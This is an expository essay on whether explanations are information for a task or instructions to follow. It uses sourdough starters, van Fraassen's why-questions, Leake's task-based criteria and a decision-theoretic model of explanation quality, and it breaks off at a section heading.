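# Explanation as information for a task, and its relation to instructions a system can follow

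## The question and the terms it needs

People give explanations of what a word means, how to bake a pie, why a car skidded, and why they took one job over another. Philosophers of science have mostly studied explanations of why things happen, and for much of the twentieth century they looked for a structure that all such explanations share. Other philosophers and some artificial intelligence researchers start from the person who receives the explanation. They hold that an explanation is information someone needs to do something, and a few go further and treat explanations as instructions. The difference matters to anyone building a computer system whose users will ask why it did what it did, because the builder has to decide what counts as an answer.

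### A jar of flour and water

A sourdough starter is a mixture of flour and water in which wild yeasts and bacteria grow. Bakers use it in place of packaged yeast to make bread rise. McKenney, Nichols and colleagues (2023), in *Sourdough starters exhibit similar succession patterns but develop flour-specific climax communities*, grew forty starters from ten kinds of flour, with a routine that they adapted from recipes for home bakers. Leaving out the measurements they took along the way, it comes to this:

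1. Mix two tablespoons of flour with two tablespoons of water in a clean jar.
2. Cover the jar and leave it at room temperature for 24 hours.
3. Stir, then throw away one tablespoon of the mixture.
4. Add one tablespoon of flour and one of water, and mix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 every day for 14 days.

All forty starters rose and went on to leaven bread. Someone who had never heard of a microbe could follow the same list and expect the same result. Many people more or less do this. Calvert, Madden and colleagues (2021) remark in *A review of sourdough starters* that craft and home bakers keep their starters going without knowing which microbes live in them or what those microbes do.

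The list doesn't explain why it works. To understand that, a reader needs to know about the microbes. Bacteria that arrive with the flour feed on its sugars and produce acid. The mixture soon becomes too sour for most of the organisms that spoil food, but lactic acid bacteria and certain yeasts tolerate the acid and take over. The yeasts then produce most of the gas that lifts the dough. McKenney and colleagues measured the acidity with test paper. The average pH (lower numbers mean more acid) fell from 5.3 on the first day to 3.7 on the third, then hardly changed. The height of the rise didn't settle until about day ten. *Mechanistic Insight into Yeast Bloom in a Lactic Acid Bacteria Relaying-Community* reports that in six batches of wheat sourdough, the yeasts multiplied only after the lactic acid bacteria had.

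A baker doesn't need any of this while the starter develops as expected. But many new starters swell dramatically on day two or three and then go quiet, often until about day seven. King Arthur Baking's *Feeding and Maintaining Your Sourdough Starter*, a standard recipe from an American flour company, allows five days in all, so a baker who trusts the timetable may see no activity on the day the starter should be ready. The five steps above don't tell her whether it is dead or whether she should feed it more.

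Debra Wink, in *The Pineapple Juice Solution, Part 2*, found an answer by studying the microbes. She took samples of a starter in its day-two surge to two laboratories, which found three kinds of bacteria, including the gas-producing *Leuconostoc citreum*, and no yeast. In her trials, the gas-producing bacteria stopped growing once the pH fell to 4.5, and yeasts did not start growing until it reached about 3.5, so nothing visible happened in between. These findings led to two changes to the recipe. Using pineapple juice instead of water makes the mixture too acidic for the gas-producing bacteria from the start. Feeding the starter sparingly until the yeasts appear limits how much fresh flour and water dilute the acid.

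McKenney and colleagues instead attribute the early surge to yeasts that come in with the flour. This is a hypothesis that their data cannot confirm, because they sequenced only bacterial DNA. Wink's laboratory results are more direct but come from a single starter. The five steps work whichever explanation is right, but the dispute matters to someone who wants to change the steps or know what to do when they fail.

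### Four requests

A baker might ask four different kinds of question about the jar. If she asks "How do I make a starter?", she wants to know how to do something, and the numbered list answers her. If she asks "How does a starter raise bread?", she wants to know how something works, and the answer describes what each part contributes: bacteria make acid, yeasts make gas, and dough traps the gas. If she asks "Why did my starter go flat on Thursday?", she wants to know why something happened, and a good answer identifies what made the difference to that jar on that day, perhaps a cold kitchen or too large a feeding. If she asks "Why should I believe that bacteria caused the first rise?", she wants grounds for a claim, such as Wink's laboratory results.

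English speakers use "why" and "because" for both causes and grounds, and something can easily be one without being the other. When a starter rises and then collapses, it leaves a line of residue on the glass, which McKenney and colleagues used to measure the greatest height reached in each jar. The line is an excellent reason to believe that the starter rose overnight, but it doesn't explain why the starter rose. Decisions are more awkward, because "Why did you throw it out?" can be about what led the baker to do it or whether she was right to, and people often answer one question when the other was meant.

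An answer to one request can also help with another. Wink, for example, used an explanation of how a starter works to figure out how to make one. Such cases are largely why people are tempted to think that explaining and instructing are fundamentally the same activity.

The main philosophical theories of explanation deal with only part of this range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, philosophers meant them to cover explanations of why things happen, not explanations of how to bake a pie or justifications of a decision. Three of these theories matter for later disputes. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from true statements, at least one of which is a law of nature. Causal theorists such as Wesley Salmon hold that to explain an event is to identify what caused it. Philip Kitcher,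 who defended the unification account, held that scientists explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many different phenomena.

None of these accounts makes the success of an explanation depend on what its receiver wants to do with it. Hempel knew that his model allowed useless explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* reports his reply that practical value was not for philosophical analysis to determine. Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein gave a much larger role to the person asking for the explanation.

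### Instructions, tasks and understanding

Philosophers call the thing being explained the *explanandum*. It may be a fact (sourdough starters turn sour), an event (one starter collapsed on Thursday) or an ability (a baker can revive it). Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used the word only for the sentence describing the phenomenon, though the difference seldom matters. Someone who asks a *why-question* wants the reasons or causes of something rather than instructions for doing it.

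An *instruction* is a direction to perform an action, possibly under a stated condition. Examples are "Add one tablespoon of flour" and Wink's advice to go back to whole-grain flour if the mixture has stopped getting sourer after three days. A *procedure* is an ordered set of instructions that a person or machine can carry out, so whether a list of instructions is a procedure depends on who or what has to follow it. Most bakers can easily follow "Wait until it smells yeasty", but a machine without a suitable sensor can't.

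A *task* is something a person or system is trying to achieve, with a standard for success. Baking a loaf that rises is a task, and so is predicting which of two jars of sourdough starter will rise first. Without the standard, any aim would count as a task. Someone who wants to know why starters turn sour, for no further purpose, is trying to achieve something in a loose sense, but it is hard to say what would count as success other than having the explanation.

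*Know-how* is knowledge of how to do something. Someone can have a correct description of the method and still lack it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a learner watches a swimmer while an instructor points and says, truly, that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner believes it, and so knows a true answer to "How could I swim?", but might still drown in the pool. Philosophers who think that know-how is knowledge of facts often reply that the learner knows the right fact in the wrong way, by observation rather than practically. Carlotta Pavese, who defends this reply, compares the practical way of representing a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into operations so small that the system can already perform each one. The comparison also suggests that the sourdough list works so well for strangers because nearly everyone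 can already stir, cover and wait.

*Understanding why* is grasping the reasons for something well enough to draw and apply conclusions from them. Memorising the right sentence is not enough, since a baker might memorise "the yeasts grow once the mixture is acid" and still never work out that heavy feeding will hold a young starter back. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, reports wide agreement among philosophers of knowledge that understanding why involves certain abilities, including constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Many have inferred from this that understanding why is a kind of know-how. Sullivan rejects the inference because people exercise the same cognitive abilities in ordinary knowledge of facts. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, connects understanding more closely to action, holding that someone who understands why something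 is so must be able to form rational intentions from a successful explanation of it, across a range of conceivable conditions.

On either view, someone can have practical know-how without understanding why, or understand why without having the know-how. Calvert and colleagues' bakers have the know-how without the microbiology, and a microbiologist who has never baked might understand the microbiology but not know how to bake.

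### Three claims

Anyone who links explanation to use may be making any of three claims. The *task claim* is that an explanation is good to the extent that it gives its receiver information needed for a task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) defend a recent version of it for explanations of how AI models behave in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They object that researchers usually score such explanations on properties only weakly tied to the purposes explanations serve, and they propose to value an explanation by the improvement it makes possible on a specified decision task. The *instruction claim* is that one can give this information as instructions. The *self-explanation claim* is that a system has explained its own behaviour when it has given its user such information.

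Someone who accepts the task claim can still reject the instruction claim. A baker whose task is to keep a sourdough starter going wherever she lives will meet flours and temperatures that no recipe writer foresaw. If she knows that the mixture has to turn acid before the yeasts will grow, she can work out what to do in most of these conditions, so the account of the microbes is a good explanation for her by the standard of the task claim. A list of instructions helps her only under the conditions its writer thought of. Somebody can always add the missing instruction after a difficulty comes up, such as waiting longer in a cold kitchen. It does not follow that somebody could have supplied all of these instructions in advance, when she needs them.

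Wink stopped tying the process to a fixed number of days, because kitchens differ, and instead described four phases that a baker can recognise by taste, bubbles and smell. She attached conditional instructions to several of the phases, which put much of the microbiology into instructional form. A defender of the instruction claim might try to cover the rest with one more instruction, "Do whatever lets the acid build up." But a baker can follow it only if she already knows what lets the acid build up, and that was the information she lacked. The defender may have a better reply, but the task claim does not supply one, since it concerns what the information is worth to the baker, not the form it takes.

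The self-explanation claim can fail for a different reason. Suppose a heated cabinet that feeds a starter automatically misses a feeding one evening. The owner presses a button marked "Why?" and reads on the display that a young starter needs time to turn acidic, so one should not feed it too often. The advice is sound and improves her next starter, but the cabinet missed the feeding because flour had jammed in the hopper. She has received information that she needed for her task, so if the self-explanation claim is true, the cabinet has explained itself. Most people would say it has not. They would want a *faithful explanation*, meaning an account of a system's behaviour that matches the process that produced it.

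A defender of the task claim can side with them, because the claim ranks explanations from better to worse but does not determine what counts as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of scientific explanation gives the example of a field guide's account of a bird's appearance. The account may be perfectly accurate, yet all the main theories class it as description and not as an explanation of anything that interests biologists. It is still very useful to a birdwatcher who needs to tell two species apart, so usefulness is not enough to make something an explanation.

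The task claim can account for the cabinet's failure if we change the task. Suppose the owner wants to get the cabinet working again. Then she needs to know about the jammed hopper, and the advice on acidity is useless to her, even if it greatly improves her bread. The same message can succeed at one task and fail at another, so it matters a great deal who chooses the task.

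## Judging an explanation by the task it serves

Norwood Russell Hanson, a philosopher of science, imagined several people explaining the same road death. The physician blames haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a faulty brake block, and the town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) adds that we can't simply pool these answers, because they take different things as given. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that with lower shrubs the accident need not have happened, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says the same about better brakes.

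Van Fraassen concluded that the facts of the accident don't establish any one factor as *the* cause. Science describes a large net of relevant factors, and the interests of the people talking determine which of them count as the explanation.

### Why-questions and a tower

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which he writes as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. The *topic* P is the fact someone asks about. The *contrast class* X is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The *relevance relation* R specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants.

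The contrast class matters because people can use the same words to ask different questions. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers don't, "He had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. If everyone at his country club has untreated syphilis and someone asks why he alone got paresis, there is no known medical answer. The relevance relation can vary too. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that guests are coming. If he and his son are rewiring the house, he may want to hear about the switch.

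"Because A" is a direct answer when A bears relation R to the topic and its contrast class. The answer is true if A and the topic are true and the other members of that class are false. The word "because" adds only that A is the sort of reason requested.

Van Fraassen applied this apparatus to an old problem for Hempel's account of explanation as deduction from laws. Suppose a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length l when the sun stands at angle α. Since light travels in straight lines, l = h / tan α. Anyone who knows the angle can deduce that a 100-foot pole casts, say, a 75-foot shadow. They can also deduce the height from the shadow, since h = l × tan α, but hardly anyone would say that the pole is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. Hempel's model provides no way to distinguish the deduction that explains from the one that doesn't.

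Van Fraassen thought the difference came from people's interests, in which case a change of context should sometimes reverse it. He illustrated this with a short story. A visitor to a French country house complains that a tower's shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old. The height then determines the length of the shadow. That night a maid tells the visitor that the tower marks where the Chevalier killed a servant he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and the tower had to be that high to do so, which means that in her version the shadow explains the height.

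Interests matter much less in van Fraassen's account of what makes one answer better than another. He asks how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer makes it irrelevant. An answer can favour the topic without making it more probable. In one of his examples, there are a thousand possible outcomes, and the topic starts as one of the ten most likely, each with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090, but every other outcome then has a probability of about 0.0009, so the topic is now roughly a hundred times likelier than any alternative.

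He illustrates irrelevance with a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admits both at about the same rate. The gap arises because women apply more often to the departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, we learn nothing more about why she was rejected from the fact that she is a woman.

None of these tests refers to what the questioner will do with the answer, so van Fraassen is not quite committed to the task claim. But someone who does hold it can build the task into R, for instance by asking only for causes that a mechanic could fix.

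### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on R. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) shows how, without limits, any truth can be made the answer to a why-question about any other. Let A be "Sourdough starters turn sour", let the topic B be "President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963", and let the contrast class X contain B and its negation. Let R be the relation that holds only between A and this topic and contrast class, so that R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. If the people talking accept that Kennedy died that day, and nothing they believe rules out an answer, then "Because sourdough starters turn sour" is the only direct answer to the question "Why did Kennedy die that day?"

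Kitcher and Salmon's own example was astrology. If van Fraassen's relevance relation R is the influence of the stars, his theory allows a true description of the planets' positions to explain why Kennedy died on November 22 and not on another date in 1963. They thought a theory of explanation should give us grounds to reject such a question, and that van Fraassen's did not.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen's account does rule out astrological explanations. Following Alan Richardson, they cite a passage in which van Fraassen says that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can make it relevant to an explanation. Accepted science has no place for astral influence, so he too would reject a question that asks for an astrological explanation. They also argue that people can find out which relations are objective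 only through their best theories. When Kitcher and Salmon use twentieth-century science to dismiss astrology, they are judging relevance the way van Fraassen says people do.

This has an unwelcome consequence, which his defenders openly accept. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, grants that an astrological explanation would be admissible among people whose background knowledge included astrology. Lloyd and Anderson likewise hold that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question.

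The reply deals with the sourdough and the stars but helps less with the flagpole. The height and the shadow both appear in one accepted equation, so a rule that admits only scientifically relevant factors does not obviously exclude either. Kitcher makes a related objection to the tower story. An ideal answer to "Why is it that high?" would derive the height from the builder's plans, how well they worked and the stability of the result. The shadow's length helps the visitor only because he learns about those plans from it. The story doesn't show why the shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics can't explain the height by themselves. Cani concedes that van Fraassen didn't solve the problem as Hempel's critics had posed it, but credits him with reinterpreting it.

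People's interests, then, seem to affect which causes of an event they pick out, but can't turn an effect into a cause. A defender of the task claim can accept this. Changing a flagpole's shadow won't make the pole taller, so the backwards deduction from shadow to height is useless to someone who wants a taller pole. But it is useless because of how poles and shadows are connected, which doesn't depend on the person's purposes.

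### Achinstein's instructions to the explainer

Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), doubted that why-questions cover everything people want explained. After an airliner crashed on take-off in a Denver snowstorm, he could think of many reasons for a crash in such weather, but he wondered how the plane could have flipped onto its back. Any account consistent with the known facts would answer him, even if the plane did not flip that way. Conversely, a mourner who asks why someone had to die may already know the medical cause and want sympathy.

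Peter Achinstein's theory covers more than why-questions. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he starts with the act of explaining. Someone explains a matter when she says something intending to make it understandable, by getting her audience to know a correct answer to a question about it. Most questions have many correct answers, so Achinstein makes understanding relative to *instructions*, his term for rules about what an answer must be like. A person can understand why a starter went flat in a way that satisfies "Name the organisms involved" without understanding it in a way that satisfies "Name something the baker did."

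In a case of Achinstein's that Cani discusses, Ernest Rutherford explained how alpha and beta particles scatter by describing the nuclear structure of atoms. Achinstein held that the explanation succeeded partly because physicists already agreed that one should explain such things by the microscopic structure of matter. That agreement works as an instruction in Achinstein's sense. Cani observes that it is compatible with Rutherford having described atoms as they really are.

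Achinstein's instructions are for the explainer. They specify what kind of answer to look for, and the listener need not follow or even hear them. Suppose a baker's friend follows the instruction "Name something the baker did" and says of the starter, "You overfed it on Tuesday." The baker may then feed the starter less, but her friend has only described what she did and hasn't told her to change it. Achinstein's theory therefore does not support the instruction claim, which is about directions for the listener.

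Achinstein's account comes closer to the task claim. He thinks instructions suit an audience when following them would give people a kind of understanding they lack, want and would find valuable. But people may value understanding purely out of curiosity. In *Peter Achinstein y el carácter pragmático de la explicación*, Garzón Rodríguez attributes to Achinstein the stronger thesis that every explanation is pragmatic, and finds his argument for it unconvincing.

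### Leake's eight purposes

David Leake, an artificial intelligence researcher, tied the quality of an explanation to specific tasks and wrote a program to judge explanations on that basis. In *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations* (1990), he criticised two groups for overlooking the purposes explanations serve. Psychologists who studied attribution asked whether people explain an action by the person or by the situation. One of their principles was that if John dislikes a film that nearly everyone else enjoys, people will look for the reason in John. This principle did not consider why anyone wanted to know. Researchers in explanation-based learning wrote programs that learned from explanations of examples, but usually assumed that someone would supply a good, complete explanation.

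Leake thought an explanation should be judged by the task it serves, not by its completeness. If a man whose house was robbed learns that the robber chose it because a window was open, he knows enough to protect himself. A full account of the robber's motives would not make the house safer. A police officer who wants to blame his superiors will be more interested in the lack of patrols, and a social worker trying to rehabilitate the robber will want to know his motives.

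Leake treats an explanation as a chain of plausible inferences from premises to the event, which makes the event more credible without proving that it had to happen. He then asks what the premises must be like for the chain to serve a given purpose. He counts eight purposes but lists them under seven headings, which is consistent if preventing an event and bringing it about count as two purposes under one heading.

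The first task is learning to *predict* the event next time, and an explanation that serves it needs four properties. Its premises must lead to the outcome strongly enough that someone who met them again would expect it (predictive force). The predictor must be able to find out that the premises hold (knowability), and they must hold early enough for him to benefit from changing his prediction (timeliness). At least one premise must be unusual (distinctiveness). Suppose a gambler explains a team's surprising defeat by its lack of concentration. He probably can't observe that before the next match, although the coach might notice it in the locker room. If he has to bet before the match begins, realising it after the first play is too late. And if the team never concentrates, he needs to know what was different this time, such as an injury to its star.

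*Preventing* an event requires a premise that actually causes it (causal force) and that the explainer can block (controllability). Leake shows why this isn't enough with the example of a man who burns a cake. He knows that the cake got too hot and that the remedy is to turn the oven down. But if he bakes everything at a lower temperature from now on, the things that used to come out perfectly will be underdone. He needs to know when to turn it down, so an explanation that helps him prevent the next burnt cake must also let him predict it in time.

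To *bring about* an event, the explainer needs a whole set of causes, whereas blocking one is enough to prevent it. Each cause in the set must be either controllable or so routine that it will probably be present anyway.

An explanation used for *repair* must identify a cause that someone can feasibly fix (repairability). "There's something wrong with the engine" may be true of any breakdown, but the only repair it suggests is a new engine, which most drivers can't afford. The cause must also be independent of earlier causes. If a short circuit burned out a television's transformer, a new transformer will burn out too unless somebody fixes the short circuit. Leake regards repair as one case of choosing a response to the current situation, and the available responses determine how much detail is enough. An insurer deciding whether a death was suicide only needs to know that the person died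 in an airliner crash, but the family's lawyer also needs to know whether negligence caused the crash.

To *assign blame*, people look for someone who could have prevented the event or who willingly contributed to its causes. They may also blame someone who could neither predict nor control the outcome, if his contribution was itself a bad act. Leake's example is a drug dealer whose customer dies of an overdose.

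He only sketches the last three purposes. A passenger who works out that the driver's odd route avoids rush-hour traffic has *learned a new plan*. An economist may explain layoffs to *test a theory*, which requires an explanation that uses the theory. And someone may explain an event to *change other people's view of it*, like a driver who tells his passengers he took the wrong turn because their conversation was so captivating.

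This last case doesn't fit well with the others because the driver and his passengers want different things. Leake judges explanations by the explainer's task, and he concentrates on people who explain surprising events for their own benefit, so the explainer and the user are mostly the same person. Here, an explanation that flatters the passengers succeeds at the driver's task even if they learn nothing about his driving. Anyone who judges an explanation by its usefulness has to specify whom it should be useful to, and Leake's criteria don't settle this when the two parties' interests diverge.

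### Two explanations of a recall

Leake's program, ACCEPTER, read stories and requested an explanation when something in them didn't fit its expectations. The user selected an explanation, and the program checked whether it removed the anomaly and whether it supplied what was needed for a purpose the user chose. The program could make the second check for four of the purposes: prediction, repair, prevention and blame.

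Leake demonstrates the program on an imaginary recall of Audi cars. One explanation is that Audi had contracted production out to the Acme Car Company, whose quality control was bad. The other is that the transmissions had a flaw and Audi's quality control department didn't check transmissions. Both could be true. Leake asked the program to judge each explanation for someone who wants to repair the defect.

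For repair, ACCEPTER required a cause that was repairable, that predicted the problem, and that no other condition would restore after the repair. It checked the premises of the first explanation for such a cause. To test whether Audi's contract with Acme was repairable, it searched through a hierarchy of increasingly general concepts for a standard repair plan attached to any of them. It found none, and a mechanic couldn't change a past contract anyway. The same search on Acme's bad quality control also found no plan, so ACCEPTER rejected the explanation.

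With the second explanation, the program examined the fact that the faulty transmission was part of the car. Its stored knowledge included the generalisation that replacing a faulty part usually fixes the problem. Replacing the transmission was a repair plan, so the program accepted the explanation.

The verdict seems right, though it depends on the plans someone had already stored. It may also be a little generous, because a mechanic who fits another transmission from the same unchecked supply could see the fault return. The independence test is meant to catch such problems, but Leake's printed output for the second explanation shows only the repairability test. An Audi manager who wanted to prevent another recall might well prefer the explanation that was no use to the mechanic.

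ACCEPTER judged plausibility separately from usefulness, so a false explanation would not pass just because it was useful. Leake's criteria also apply to causes in a chain that leads to the event. The feeding cabinet answered "Why?" with advice about acidity. That advice would fail a test of causal force, however useful it was to the owner, because acidity did not contribute to the missed feeding.

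### Do people's goals change their ratings?

Leake claimed that theories which ignore purpose can't account for the explanations people choose, but he supported this with examples, not data. Nadya Vasilyeva, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo tested the idea experimentally in *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations* (2015). They asked people to rate explanations that cited a thing's category, a mechanism or a function, and they varied the kind of judgement participants expected to make afterwards. Participants gave an explanation relatively higher ratings when it rested on a relationship that would support that judgement.

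This is evidence against the view that people rate explanations on a single scale, regardless of what they plan to do next. It is weaker evidence for the task claim, because participants who know what judgement is coming may take the request for an explanation to be a different question, with a different relevance relation, and rate the answers accordingly. Van Fraassen would predict the same ratings without assuming that a good explanation is a useful one.

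Ratings also record what people think of an explanation, and people can be wrong about what will help them. The man with the burnt cake might give top marks to "The cake got too hot" and then underbake his next several cakes. We would have to look at his baking to find out whether the explanation helped him. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard try to formally measure how much an explanation improves what the listener does.

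## Measuring an explanation by how much better the listener acts

Leake gave each purpose its own list of requirements. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) use the same measure for all purposes, which is how much better the listener's choices turn out, on average, after hearing the explanation. They take the idea of putting communication first from Potochnik, who complained in *Scientific Explanation* that most philosophers ignore an explanation's audience or treat it as a side issue. Potochnik also held that an explanation must depict what is actually responsible for the thing being explained. Harding and colleagues keep a version of this requirement, taken from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation.

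### What would have been different

A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how the value of each depends on others. Suppose Alice comes back from a work trip to Rome with a tan. A simple model has four yes-or-no variables: whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, whether she went to a tanning salon, and whether she is tanned. The rule for the last is that she is tanned if she was in sunny Rome or went to the salon.

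An *intervention* sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model's rules unchanged. If Alice avoided the salon and we intervene to keep her out of Rome, the rule implies that she has no tan. Hitchcock and Woodward add that an intervention may affect the outcome only through the variable it sets, which is also what a controlled experiment aims for. If Alice had skipped Rome and spent the week at the salon, we couldn't tell from her tan what Rome contributed.

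Woodward (2000) argues that explanatory relationships are those people could in principle use for manipulation and control, because they show how the thing being explained would change if something else changed. He and Hitchcock say that such relationships answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The interventions can be hypothetical, so nobody has to be able to carry them out.

Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills shows why this matters. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that to explain a fact is to give information that would have made it less surprising to the listener. Suppose a listener knows that the pills prevent pregnancy but doesn't know whether men can get pregnant. Learning that a certain man takes them makes the listener less surprised that the man isn't pregnant. This counts as an explanation by Gärdenfors's test, but the man still wouldn't get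 pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

Harding and colleagues therefore build causation into the meaning of "because". "She is tanned because she was in Rome" is true only if being in Rome was an *actual cause* of the tan, meaning that the trip contributed to it. The usual test is whether Alice would have no tan without the trip. That test fails if she went to both sunny Rome and the salon, since either would have been enough to tan her. Harding and colleagues want both to count as causes in such a case, and otherwise leave the definition of a cause to others.

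This lets them answer the objection that van Fraassen's relevance relation could be anything. For them the relation is always causal dependence, which also rules out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow. The physician, the barrister and the carriage-builder in Hanson's road accident all cite parts of one causal model, and each picks the part his audience can use. The barrister, for instance, addresses a jury that has to decide about the driver. Usefulness therefore has a narrower role here than in the plain task claim, since it only ranks answers that already cite causes.

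### Bob and his thatched roof

In the main worked example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He thinks four causal models are equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought matters, a fire needs both, or either one is enough. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it.

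His *decision problem* consists of the actions open to him and how good each would be in each possible situation. Harding and colleagues give it these rewards:

| | Thatch only | Drought only | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Keeping the roof is a mistake whenever thatch is among the causes of fires. Otherwise it saves him the expense.

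The model starts with a *literal listener*, who takes a message m at face value. Let w stand for one complete possibility, meaning a causal model together with the facts of the case. The listener's new probability for w is

P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [1 if m is true in w, 0 if not].

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bob discards every model in which the message is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 1. "Because the roof was thatched" is false only in the drought-only model, so he gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. "Because there was a drought" is false only in the thatch-only model. Each answer rules out one of the four models, so they are equally informative.

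Bob then has to act. If r(a, w) is the reward for action a in possibility w, the chance that he chooses a is

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σ P₀(w | m) × r(a, w)),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities. It is the reward he expects from a, given what he now believes. The number β measures how reliably he picks the better action. At zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he becomes certain to take whatever looks best.

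The paper usually assumes that the listener always takes the action that looks best, but that assumption doesn't suit this example. Before Alice answers, Bob expects −1/2 from keeping his roof and 0 from replacing it, so under that assumption he would replace it without asking anyone. With β = 1, Bob replaces the roof 62% of the time if he hears nothing, 73% if he hears about the thatch, and 58% if he hears about the drought.

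Next comes the speaker. Alice knows the true possibility w, and she works out what a literal listener would gain from each message:

U(m, w) = Σ π₀(a | m) × r(a, w).

The sum here runs over his actions. She then chooses her message with probability

S(m | w) ∝ exp(γ × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)]).

Cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message, and γ plays the same role for Alice as β does for Bob. Suppose a fire in fact needs both thatch and drought. Keeping the roof is then worth −1, so Bob's average reward is −0.27 if Alice mentions the thatch and −0.42 if she mentions the drought. If she says nothing, it is −0.38, so mentioning the drought leaves him slightly worse off than silence, even though the drought was a cause.

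The last character is the *pragmatic listener*, who also considers why Alice said this and not something else:

P₁(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × S(m | w).

If Alice always sends the more useful message, she will mention the thatch in all three models where thatch matters, and the drought only when the thatch is harmless. If Bob knows this, he learns nothing extra from "because the roof was thatched", but he would conclude from "because there was a drought" that his roof was safe.

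Finally, the *goodness* of an explanation is the listener's average reward after hearing it minus his average reward without it:

Goodness(m, w) = Σ π₁(a | m) × r(a, w) − Σ π(a) × r(a, w).

Here π₁ is how the pragmatic listener chooses, and π is how he would have chosen on his prior beliefs. With the numbers above, mentioning the thatch has a goodness of −0.27 − (−0.38), or about 0.11. A negative score means Alice would have done better to say nothing.

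### Why not just tell him to replace the roof?

Harding and colleagues note that their example is unusual, because most people who ask why something happened don't have a single known choice to make. If they did, the authors say, they would "cut out the explanatory middle-man and ask directly for a recommendation".

The numbers support the remark. Suppose Bob does whatever Alice tells him. If she says "Replace your roof", he gets 0 instead of −0.38, which is more than three times the improvement the explanation gave him. The explanation leaves Bob to work out what to do, and with β = 1 he still gets it wrong 27% of the time. When the speaker knows the task and the listener trusts her, the instruction will tend to score higher than the explanation on a measure based only on results.

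The paper's answer is to make Alice unsure what Bob wants. He may want to avoid a fire, or he may be tired of the upkeep and hope the house burns down so that he can collect the insurance. In the second case, the two rows of rewards are swapped. "Because the roof was thatched" is now the more useful answer because Bob can act on it whichever goal he has, replacing the thatch to avoid a fire or keeping it if he wants one. "Replace your roof" helps him only if he wants to avoid a fire, and works against him otherwise.

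A defender of instructions has two decent replies. First, Alice could say "Replace it if you don't want a fire, and keep it if you do," which would serve both men. Second, if Bob knows that Alice thinks he wants to avoid a fire, he can infer from "Replace your roof" that thatch is a cause of fires. He would then have the same three models he would have had after the explanation.

An example invented for this report shows the limits of these replies. The power goes off in Maya's flat while an electric heater and a kettle are both running. She thinks three causes are equally likely. The two appliances may together overload the circuit, the heater may have a fault that cuts the power whenever it is on, or the kettle may have such a fault. Tonight she wants tea. Tomorrow she will want to heat the room with the kettle off. Another power cut would destroy her unsaved work, and she assigns that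 loss a value of −3.

| | Overload | Faulty heater | Faulty kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight: boil the kettle with the heater off | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Tonight: go without tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomorrow: use the old heater | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Tomorrow: buy a new heater | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assume Maya always takes the action with the highest expected reward. With no help she goes without tea, because boiling the kettle has an expected reward of −1/3. She buys a new heater tomorrow for the same reason, so she gets a reward of 0 on both days.

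Her friend, an electrician, knows that the circuit was overloaded. If he tells her, "Turn the heater off before you boil the kettle," she gets her tea and scores 1. If he says instead, "Because the heater and the kettle together draw too much current," she can work out that she should turn the heater off first, and she also scores 1. For tonight's task, the instruction is as good as the explanation.

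Tomorrow the explanation helps her more than the instruction does. She knows from the explanation that the heater is safe on its own, so she uses it and scores 1 again. With only the instruction, she can infer that the kettle isn't faulty, since her friend wouldn't otherwise have told her to boil it, but she can't tell an overload from a faulty heater. Using the old heater then has an expected reward of −1, so she buys a new one she doesn't need.

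Her friend could have prevented this with a second instruction, "Use the old heater tomorrow," but only if he had known what she would be doing tomorrow. The explanation covered a task that he hadn't thought about. This is the best argument in this framework for explaining instead of instructing, but it holds only when the listener faces more than one task, the speaker doesn't know them all, and the listener can work out what to do from the cause. Experiments such as the navigation studies by Zhou and colleagues can test whether people get this advantage in practice.

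### When the speaker doesn't know the task

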